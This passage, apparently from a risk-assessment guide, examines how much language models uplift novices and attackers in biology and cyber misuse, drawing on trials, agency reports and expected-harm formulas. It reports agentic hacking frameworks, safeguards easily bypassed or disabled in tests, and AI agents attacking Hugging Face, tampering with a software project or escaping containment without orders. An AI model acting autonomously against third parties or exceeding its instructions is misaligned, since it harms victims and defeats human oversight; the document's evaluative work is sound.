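Models helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) was a study led by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. It gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI access could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

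One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical help with laboratory problems. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, while novices with models scored 27.7%, a U of about 5.4. Expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%.

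Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tests, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U is closer to 3.5, and an assessor who entered 4.16 in a register as U would overstate the result.

The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people took the written tests, including the virology one, and they alternated between having models and not having them instead of being randomly assigned to one group. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which most novices lack. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices. Still, the gap between novices with and without models is large and appears on seven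 of the eight tests.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices without models scored 58% and novices with them 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models gave no advantage here because both groups had received the scientific paper on which the problem was based and did not need to search for it. If so, models help novices partly by enabling them to find the right source. This explanation is tentative because a missing section in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the test.

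The safeguards made little difference. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

Trials two years earlier found much less uplift. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological threat. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. A RAND study from the same year compared small teams planning an attack with and without the models of summer 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

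### Why written tests and laboratory work diverge

The Active Site and Scale AI trials used models of about the same age, so better models cannot explain why one found a large uplift and the other did not. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Experts write the questions in a virology test, so they have already identified the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice at a laboratory bench has to do all of that before a model can help, and then judge whether the answer is good. Even in on-screen tests, novices using models often did worse than the models could do alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%.

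Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models could accept photographs of an experiment that was going wrong, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one. More practice with models might not have helped much, since heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

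The models also made mistakes that a novice could not catch. When participants had to request particular materials for one task, those with models made their first requests sooner than the control group but were right no more often. In preliminary work at Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

Such failures matter more in long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each. His chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raised every step to 90%, he would finish about 35% of the time. But if it made nine steps certain and left him with a 5% chance on the tenth, his chance of finishing would be only 5%. A written test that covered only those nine steps would make the model look extremely dangerous.

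This gap may narrow as software takes over more of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of digital biology tasks for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model also wrote and ran a program that made a robot carry out a routine procedure. A novice with access to such equipment would do less of the work by hand, so the Active Site result would be a poor guide to what he could do.

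### People with more training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help users with basic university training in biology more than they help novices, because trained users can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with problems. Neither laboratory trial tested this, since both recruited people with little or no experience.

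Most of the evidence on trained people comes from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish when they release a model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed seven developers, and only Anthropic had reported a trial with people. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with basic internet resources. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift in such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

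Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The uplift was mostly moderate, and the resulting plans looked plausible on paper but had practical gaps that the model could not close. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad plan could have changed the result. In biology, five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate, reported moderate to high uplift on most stages of a planning exercise, but every plan had critical gaps. The card describes no team that worked without the model, so these uplift ratings are the participants' own opinions.

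The same card reports an exercise with a beneficial task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical disease. Six biologists each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one, which might mean that the model made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes a similar exercise with five teams, in which the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. That still suggests that models help generalists catch up, though with so few teams the rankings are weak evidence.

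Expert ratings vary just as widely. For Mythos 5.1, reviewers rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). Biologists gave a median rating of 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

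Meanwhile, scores on written tests keep rising. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice what novices scored using 2025 models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic likewise treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, although it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. Both companies added safeguards on this basis, whereas waiting for a conclusive trial would have meant releasing the models without them.

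Trials of other models have been less alarming. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gave novices material uplift in a small planning trial, which involved no laboratory work.

### Do current models already add risk?

Researchers drew opposite conclusions before most of these trials took place. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, concluded that the language models and specialised biological tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk. It found that many studies of the risk were speculative or had weak methods, and it called for better research.

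Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that models were already adding risk. They said hands-on training is not essential, citing people who had done complex technical work without it, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that each could accurately guide a user through producing a dangerous virus. They also thought tests overlook how much models help people who already have some skill.

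The two sides differ mainly over whether accurate written guidance is enough, and the Active Site trial partly supports both. Its participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, but they completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. This counts against the claim that a model's instructions are nearly enough for a novice. But more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor, and five people completed all the core tasks using only the internet. Brent and McKelvey seem to be right that people can learn these skills without a teacher, but it is less clear that people need a language model to do so.

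Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. The better studies they wanted now exist, and the Scale AI trial found a large uplift on written work that earlier trials had not. An assessor should not apply their finding to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any they considered.

The trials neither establish nor rule out that models up to mid-2025 made novices much more capable in a laboratory. The case for added risk is stronger for people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory skills. That case rests on small trials, developers' own assessments and the plausible argument that these people are better able to use good advice. A laboratory trial with biology graduates and current models would do more to settle the dispute than another written test.

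### Fixing the criteria in advance

Trials are hard to compare when each team of researchers decides for itself who counts as a novice and how much improvement matters. A developer that settles these points after seeing the results could also choose whichever answer suits it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose to fix them beforehand. Their framework, developed by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, has three sets of criteria:

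- *Participants*: people with some relevant education but no expertise. In biology, this means at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, and no completed degree in the field.
- *Threat*: plans that cover the main stages of an attack and aim to cause at least 100 casualties.
- *Capability*: a material improvement over public tools, together with supporting measures of how good the model's instruction is and how likely the plans are to succeed.

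An improvement is material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, such as ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. It must also appear as both *generative uplift*, the improvement when people use the model to write a plan from scratch, and *revisionist uplift*, the improvement when they use it to revise a plan they already have.

Before releasing a model, Amazon tested it with 527 non-experts, divided into three groups for each type of weapon. A control group planned without the model, a second group had the model from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing how each was produced.

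Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and says that repeat tests found no criterion exceeded. Experts rated 69% of the sample in chemistry and 19% in biology as expert-level instruction, yet the model gave no material uplift over a search engine in either field. An assessor should therefore not infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers.

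The framework makes a result easier to interpret, but a model can stay below its thresholds and still help an attacker. Because the improvement has to appear in both comparisons, a model that greatly helped people write new plans would not meet the thresholds if it did nothing for existing ones. In the revision test, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day. Experts also judged the plans on paper, where a step that would fail in a laboratory may look convincing.

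An assessor can use the method without adopting Amazon's numbers. Before M's trial begins, he should write down who may take part, what the control group may use, which result will be the main one, and how large a difference would require safeguards.

### Recording a trial in the entry

A good trial lets the assessor replace "M may help a novice" with a statement of who received help, at which stage, by how much and compared with what. Using the invented results for the practice task, M's biological entry might read:

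| Field | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who | 200 adults without laboratory training, in two random groups of 100 |
| Stage | One harmless task that represents part of the laboratory work |
| Compared with what | Web search and books, with AI-written answers blocked |
| How much | 30 successes with M and 10 without it; U is 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.8 |
| Model | M without its safeguards, tested on a stated date |

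The entry should include the interval because a true U of 1.6 might require different safeguards from a true U of 5.8. The stage is just as important, because a U of 3 on one laboratory task does not mean three times as many attacks.

Results that aren't statistically significant need equally careful wording. If M had produced the Active Site figures, it would be wrong to report "no uplift". The assessor could write: "Novices with M completed the core laboratory tasks about as often as novices with the internet alone (4 of 77 against 5 of 76). The trial was too small to rule out a U as high as 2.6." He should also add the date by which someone must repeat the test, since results might differ for a newer version of M.

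## Reading real incidents of cyberattacks and armed groups

M's cyber entry can draw on real attacks, which the biological entry mostly lacks. But real attacks are harder to interpret than trials because they have no control group. Investigators have to find out whether the attackers used AI and then estimate what the attackers would have managed without it.

### What the authorities counted in autumn 2026

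British, Japanese and American authorities reported on a surge of attacks in the last months of 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission released monthly counts of breach reports in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (recent trends in data leaks through unauthorised access). Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* describes a November FBI notice about one hacking tool, and Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* covers a broader FBI warning issued on 5 December.

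| Report | Count | Attributed to AI | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 24 November | None, only "a marked rise" since September | Incidents involving AI attack tools | Victims' reports and the pattern of activity |
| Japanese commission, to 16 October | 2,094 reports since April, 830 of them in October | Nothing | None |
| FBI, November | Login attempts against more than 2,250 customer environments; about 67,000 people's data exposed in a separate attack | Both attacks | Use of Artex, an identified AI tool |
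| FBI, 5 December | None | Various stages of intrusions since at least October | The FBI's own observations |

The tools in the British report are "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model work through an attack step by step. They began as software for testers who break into networks with the owner's permission. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attacks that tried all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. An AI agent could do this, but ordinary scanning software is also fast, so a burst of activity is weaker evidence of AI use than traces of a particular framework.

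Other British figures don't show how many such attacks there have been. The NCSC's last annual review counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But the review year ended on 31 August, just before the rise, and the figures cover attacks of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running the frameworks on 8,105 machines. The tools are therefore widespread, but these figures don't measure attacks, and some of the machines may belong to legitimate testers.

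Japan's data are the best, but their link to AI is the weakest. Reports to the commission rose from 163 in May to 303 in September, or about 10 a day, and then to 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. The counts are preliminary and leave out finance and telecommunications. They may also include the same event twice, because a company and its contractor can both report it. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, points out that a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers.

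A second count rose much less. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* reports that the MM Research Institute, a market research firm in Tokyo, found 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September and a total of 485 by 13 October. The rate therefore rose by about 40%, from about 1.7 a day before October to 2.4 a day afterwards. The institute's count may lag behind the commission's, and the two may define a leak differently. Still, an assessor should not write that attacks in Japan rose fivefold, because only the number of reports is known to have risen that much.

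The commission's figures don't cover AI use. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, because such tools are good at finding weaknesses. This argument relies on what the tools can do, not on what investigators found in the breached systems. The timing gives it some support, since the British rise began in September and the FBI says attacks with Artex had begun by August.

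The FBI's November notice is better supported because it ties particular attacks to a named tool, Artex. It reports that Artex can cut the time between choosing a target and gaining privileged access to under three hours. But the figure of 2,250 environments refers to attempted logins, and the FBI did not disclose which environments the attackers breached.

How much Artex helped the attackers depends on who they were, so we can't tell from its use alone. The New York Times reported in December that officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of involvement in several breaches of US government systems. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. Without Artex, state hackers could probably still have broken into many of the same systems, but a small criminal gang might not have broken into any.

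### Whether speed, cost and number count as uplift

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks were new and that the frameworks "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But the agency also says that the frameworks all contribute to "an uplift in capability". They work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale.

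The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached the same view on 30 November, finding that the frameworks don't change attackers' methods but increase the number of organisations they target and the variety of routes they try. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled. The NCSC had predicted much of this in May 2025. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported then that the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions through existing methods.

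Whether this is uplift depends on the task. The criminal group in M's cyber entry could already break into a company's network, so M might add nothing to its ability to break into one. But the group wants money from as many companies as it can reach, and for that task

successful intrusions = attempts × success rate

In an invented example, M lets the group attack ten times as many companies, but the attempts are careless and defenders stop more of them.

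| | Without M | With M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked per month | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Success rate | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Successful intrusions per month | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

With M, the group breaks into three more companies a month, but its success rate falls, so an assessor who measured only that rate would conclude that M makes the group worse at its work. The assessor should therefore count faster, less expensive or more numerous attacks as uplift whenever they increase the number of victims or the damage to each. If M only let the group finish the same two intrusions sooner, the time saved would benefit the criminals without increasing the harm to anyone else.

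A fast attack can also weaken a defence. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline may still take an hour. An intruder who needs only minutes to steal the data will often be gone before anyone acts. But the current frameworks are easy to detect, which should help defenders who have automated part of their response. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be harder to detect.

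Cheap AI agents may change who gets attacked. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so most organisations faced only crude automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can use them to examine an obscure company closely. The MM Research Institute found that leaks at Japanese firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled to 195, while leaks at firms with more than 1,000 employees rose by a third. These figures are consistent with Roth's argument but don't confirm it, because the institute did not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and small firms may have become more attractive targets for other reasons, such as their links to larger customers.

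M may contribute to an attack even when neglect also made the attack possible. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But weaknesses such as unpatched software and leaked passwords existed for years, and many did no damage because nobody had the time to look for them. An attack needs both a weakness and someone able to find it without much effort. Patching is still worth spending money on, and may well prevent more attacks than any safeguard on M.

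The phrase "typical threat actor" also leaves out beginners. A tool that gives an established gang nothing new may let a novice do something he could not do before. Criminals with little technical skill used Claude to develop ransomware and sold versions of it for $400 to $1,200, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, which draws on a 2025 report by Anthropic. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that how well users organise the AI's work, which it calls orchestration, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught on its own service, so it is weak evidence about those who use open-weight models or avoid detection.

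### Tests of what the models can do

Besides studying incidents to see which tools attackers have chosen, researchers can test what a newer model would add. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had prompted UK ministers to warn businesses that AI could find weaknesses and write attack code without human expertise. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

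Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks, and a model can be much better at one than the other. In a 2024 experiment by Richard Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of known flaws when it had their published descriptions and only 7% when it did not. Better exploitation is most useful to an attacker who already knows about a flaw and wants to use it before the victim installs the repair. Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is also different from finding a company that has left a known one open. The frameworks found such companies in the autumn attacks, so these companies are at risk even if it is unclear whether models have become better at discovering new flaws.

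In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. It later tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

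The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who also wrote *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

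This test measured capability, since no human attackers took part. A controlled study of cyber uplift would follow the same design as the biology trials, but participants would attack a practice network, with ordinary hacking software as the baseline. It would be easier to run than a laboratory trial because a realistic attack on a practice network endangers nobody. Researchers could record how many machines each group compromised, how long it took and how often a defending team noticed.

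For a novice, the capability test may come close to measuring uplift. If an agent can break into a network unaided, anyone who knows how to start it gets nearly the same result. A person who had no chance before now has a good one, so U would be infinite by Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio. Measuring uplift for the criminal group in M's entry still requires a proper comparison, because its members would have broken into some networks without the agent.

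### Chatbots in armed groups

Evidence about armed groups is harder to obtain and check than evidence about cyberattacks, where investigators can at least examine the victim's computers. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported on the use of chatbots by Boko Haram, a jihadist group that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this is evidence of observed use, so the concern extends to real users. It is not known whether chatbots have made the group's attacks more frequent or more deadly.

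Boko Haram also differs greatly from the novice in M's biological entry. It killed thousands of people before capable chatbots existed, and it has weapons, money and experienced fighters who can teach recruits. The right baseline is what those fighters already know, so advice that would greatly improve a beginner's chances might add little to theirs. But a group with people, materials and the will to kill has already overcome obstacles that stop most individuals. If it lacked only one piece of technical knowledge, a little help could have a large effect.

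An armed group might use a chatbot to translate a message, write propaganda or solve a problem with a weapon, and only the last belongs in a weapons entry. For each reported use, the assessor should record the task, how the group did it before, whether anyone acted on the answer and how the researchers know. A recovered chat log shows exactly what the model said, but a former member may be better able to explain what happened next.

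### When the attacker delegates to an agent

In the seven-link path from developer to victim, the user receives the model's output, does the remaining work and carries out the attack. An agent changes this order because the user decides to attack before the model has produced anything, and the model then does much of the work that the user would otherwise have done after receiving its output.

Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a hacker conference about a case from Argentina. The attacker chose a healthcare organisation and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how to search or what to look for. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. TechRadar reports that people intervened fewer than seven times in the espionage campaign that an AI developer reported in November 2025.

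Such an attack is still misuse because the user chose to harm that organisation, and he is no less responsible for giving the work to an agent. But he now has fewer chances to make a mistake or lose his nerve, and less need for an accomplice who might report him. An assessor who lowers an estimate because "the user would still have to do the difficult part" should check whether the agent could do that part. The cyber entry should therefore read "M may carry out much of an intrusion", where the biological entry has "M may enable".

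Delegation also gives the developer of a hosted model more time to intervene. An agent sends requests through the developer's servers for as long as it works, so the developer could stop it partway through. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models or by buying access from illegal resellers to hide their identity, and the NCSC reports that they do both.

An attacker's success may also depend on the software used with the model. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, and Loui says many get good results from older, freely available models such as DeepSeek. They combine the model with a *harness*, software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and determines when a person must step in. Testing M without a harness could badly underestimate what it can do for a criminal group. For the current baseline, the assessor should give the same harness to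 an open-weight model, because M adds little if that combination works nearly as well.

### Attacks that no user ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. When no malicious user is behind an attack, calling it "misuse" is wrong, because that blames a person who doesn't exist and directs attention to safeguards that would not have helped, such as refusals and account closures, which work against users who ask for harm. An agent that attacks somebody during an innocent task calls for limits on what it can access, close monitoring and a reliable way to shut it down.

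In the same month, researchers in a government-backed safety assessment also found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the most serious was an attempt to tamper with an open-source software project. It failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

Lists of incidents can blur the difference between misuse by a person and an AI system acting on its own. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, groups seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which AI systems took part in offensive operations or escaped their containment. The grouping makes sense for a company assessing threats to its network, since an intrusion does the same damage whoever started it. But a developer could not tell from the total how many of the seven its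 misuse safeguards might have prevented.

Many cases will fall between the two. The assessor can sort them by asking what people intended and what they told the agent to do, without having to decide whether a model can intend anything. These examples are invented:

| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Who chose the victim? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal names a company and M breaks in | Yes | The user | Misuse |
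| A criminal tells M to rob any company with weak security | Yes | M, as instructed | Misuse, with the choice of victim delegated |
| A criminal names a company, and M also breaks into its supplier without instructions | Yes | The user for the company, M for the supplier | Misuse and autonomous action |
| A tester gives M a practice network, and M attacks a real company | No | M | Autonomous action |

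The assessor should record the third case once, with both labels and a note of which victims each covers. If he labelled it only as misuse, nobody might ask why M exceeded its instructions, and if he labelled it only as autonomous action, the entry would omit the criminal. A single record with both labels lets staff working on either problem find the incident, while the totals count it once.

Sometimes investigators will know that an agent carried out an attack but not whether anyone ordered it. A malicious user has a reason to claim that his agent acted alone, and a developer may prefer an explanation that blames the user. The label in such cases should be "user's role not established", with the date and the evidence that would settle the question, such as the instructions in the agent's logs.

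## Turning measured uplift into a risk estimate

M's two entries now contain evidence about what M can do, how much it helps volunteers and how attackers have used similar tools. The estimate field is still empty because expected harm also depends on how many people try to make the weapon and how many they could kill. A U of 1.2 for a weapon that could kill many thousands may matter far more than a U of 3 for one that almost nobody tries to make.

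### The expected-harm formula

For one kind of attacker, the harm that a model adds in an average year is

added harm = N × (p₂ − p₁) × h

N is the number of attempts per year, not the number of people who could attack. p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with baseline help, and p₂ is the chance with the model. Both cover the whole attack, so an assessor cannot copy them from a trial of one laboratory task. h is the average harm from a successful attack, in deaths or money. The assessor does the calculation for each kind of attacker and adds up the results.

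The table applies the formula to two invented cases.

| | Novices | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 50 | 2 |
| Chance of success at the baseline (p₁) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with M (p₂) | 0.3% | 6% |
| U | 3 | 1.2 |
| Deaths per success (h) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Added expected deaths per year | 100 | 2,000 |

M triples the novices' chance of success and raises the experts' by only a fifth, but the expert groups account for 95% of the added deaths. U measures relative uplift, while the formula uses absolute uplift, p₂ − p₁. Absolute uplift is 0.2 percentage points for the novices and 1 percentage point for the experts, whose attacks are also far deadlier.

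*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that state programmes and groups with comparable resources may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more because they also have specialists, private data and automated laboratories. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. It also treats insiders as a distinct risk, because they can bypass checks on identity and access.

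An expected 2,000 deaths a year means one extra successful attack about every 50 years, with 100,000 deaths each time, so most years would have no extra deaths. The figure for novices would fall from 100 to 10 if their baseline already included an open-weight model that gave them a 0.28% chance of success.

### When attempts and severity change too

The simple formula assumes that M affects only the chance of success. But a model might also encourage people to try, or make a successful attack worse. Anterola and colleagues give a more general version, which subtracts the whole baseline risk from the whole risk with the model:

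added harm = (N₂ × p₂ × h₂) − (N₁ × p₁ × h₁)

Suppose M's encouragement raises the novices' attempts from 50 to 150 a year. Expected deaths rise from 50 without M to 450 with it, so M adds 400 instead of 100. If M's advice also made each attack twice as deadly, it would add 850. Putting 150 attempts into the first formula would give only 300, because it subtracts baseline risk for 100 attempts that nobody would have made without M. The general version avoids this error, so it can account for a model's effect on people's willingness to attack.

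### How far one input moves the answer

Each row below changes one input in the invented expert case and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| One attempt every ten years instead of two a year | 100 |
| Success with M is 5.1% instead of 6% | 200 |
| Success with M is 8% instead of 6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 deaths per success instead of 100,000 | 100 |
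| 1 million deaths per success instead of 100,000 | 20,000 |

The answer ranges from 100 to 20,000, and two of the changes bring the expert groups level with the novices. Trials could not settle the matter. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,200 expert groups with M and as many without it, according to the usual sample-size formula. A trial also could not measure the number of attempts.

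An assessor can check the baseline against history. The invented expert case implies an average of one successful attack every ten years without M, each killing 100,000 people. No terrorist group has carried out a biological attack on anything like that scale. If the inputs were right, the chance of going 30 years without such an attack would be only about 5%, so an assessor working with real data would probably have to lower at least one input.

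### A six-step method for building the estimate

A number on its own gives a reader no way to see which input to question. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure, developed at SaferAI, that keeps the inputs visible:

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and method. Standard lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they keep a small, plausible and varied set.
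2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing each stage and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate each of these without AI, using past incidents, statistics and expert review.
4. They choose indicators of AI capability. These are usually benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, that the best models are still far from completing.
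5. They ask experts how each input would change if attackers had a model able to do tasks up to a stated difficulty.
6. They combine the answers in a simulation.

In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts first work alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their figures. The simulation picks a value for every input from one expert's ranges, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times with different experts and values. An analyst can use the resulting spread of totals to estimate, for example, how likely yearly damage is to exceed $1 billion.

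The researchers also tested whether their review would catch bad inputs. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small and involved only one reviewer.

The method has weaknesses that matter for weapons. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although an easier attack might attract more people. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so the method also tends to underestimate rare, extreme outcomes, which are the main reason for concern in biology. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such outcomes separately.

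### The method applied to cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They asked each of the nine for as many as 50 estimates, with reasons, and then held a second round. To cover the wider set of scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional security specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

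With the best models of autumn 2025, expected yearly losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from amateur phishing rose most. Losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated specialists expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the specialists also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off some high values and lowered the average, so the fall is poor evidence that AI hinders state hackers.

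In the ransomware scenario, the risk estimate depended heavily on who supplied the inputs. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the inputs together made the gap much larger, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities.

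Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date, because they assume a model that solves 55% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark, and by July 2026 the best models solved about 93%.

In their paper on harmonising thresholds, Anterola and colleagues apply the same kind of modelling to a newer AI model, but without an expert panel. They take an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, divide it among ten kinds of attack, and use their own assumptions for the other inputs. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to that cost. The added cost ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion as the estimate for existing cybercrime varies from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

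Some of their inputs conflict. They use a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies' networks because Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs on a test network. When they instead multiply together the chances of completing each stage from the ransomware scenario, they get 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold difference as an open question.

The total also counts only the extra attacks that AI causes. If existing phishing attackers became as successful as the new ones, the general formula would raise the added harm from phishing from $19 billion to $35 billion. But the calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, which makes the total too high. Anterola and colleagues are confident only in a much looser claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. That claim holds across their whole range for existing cybercrime, even with large allowances for better defences.

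### Why the biological model has no total

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The overall chance of success is the chance of completing the first stage multiplied by the chance of completing each later stage, given success in the earlier ones. As in the earlier ten-step project, a large gain at one stage, such as planning, may add little to the overall chance if another stage remains very difficult.

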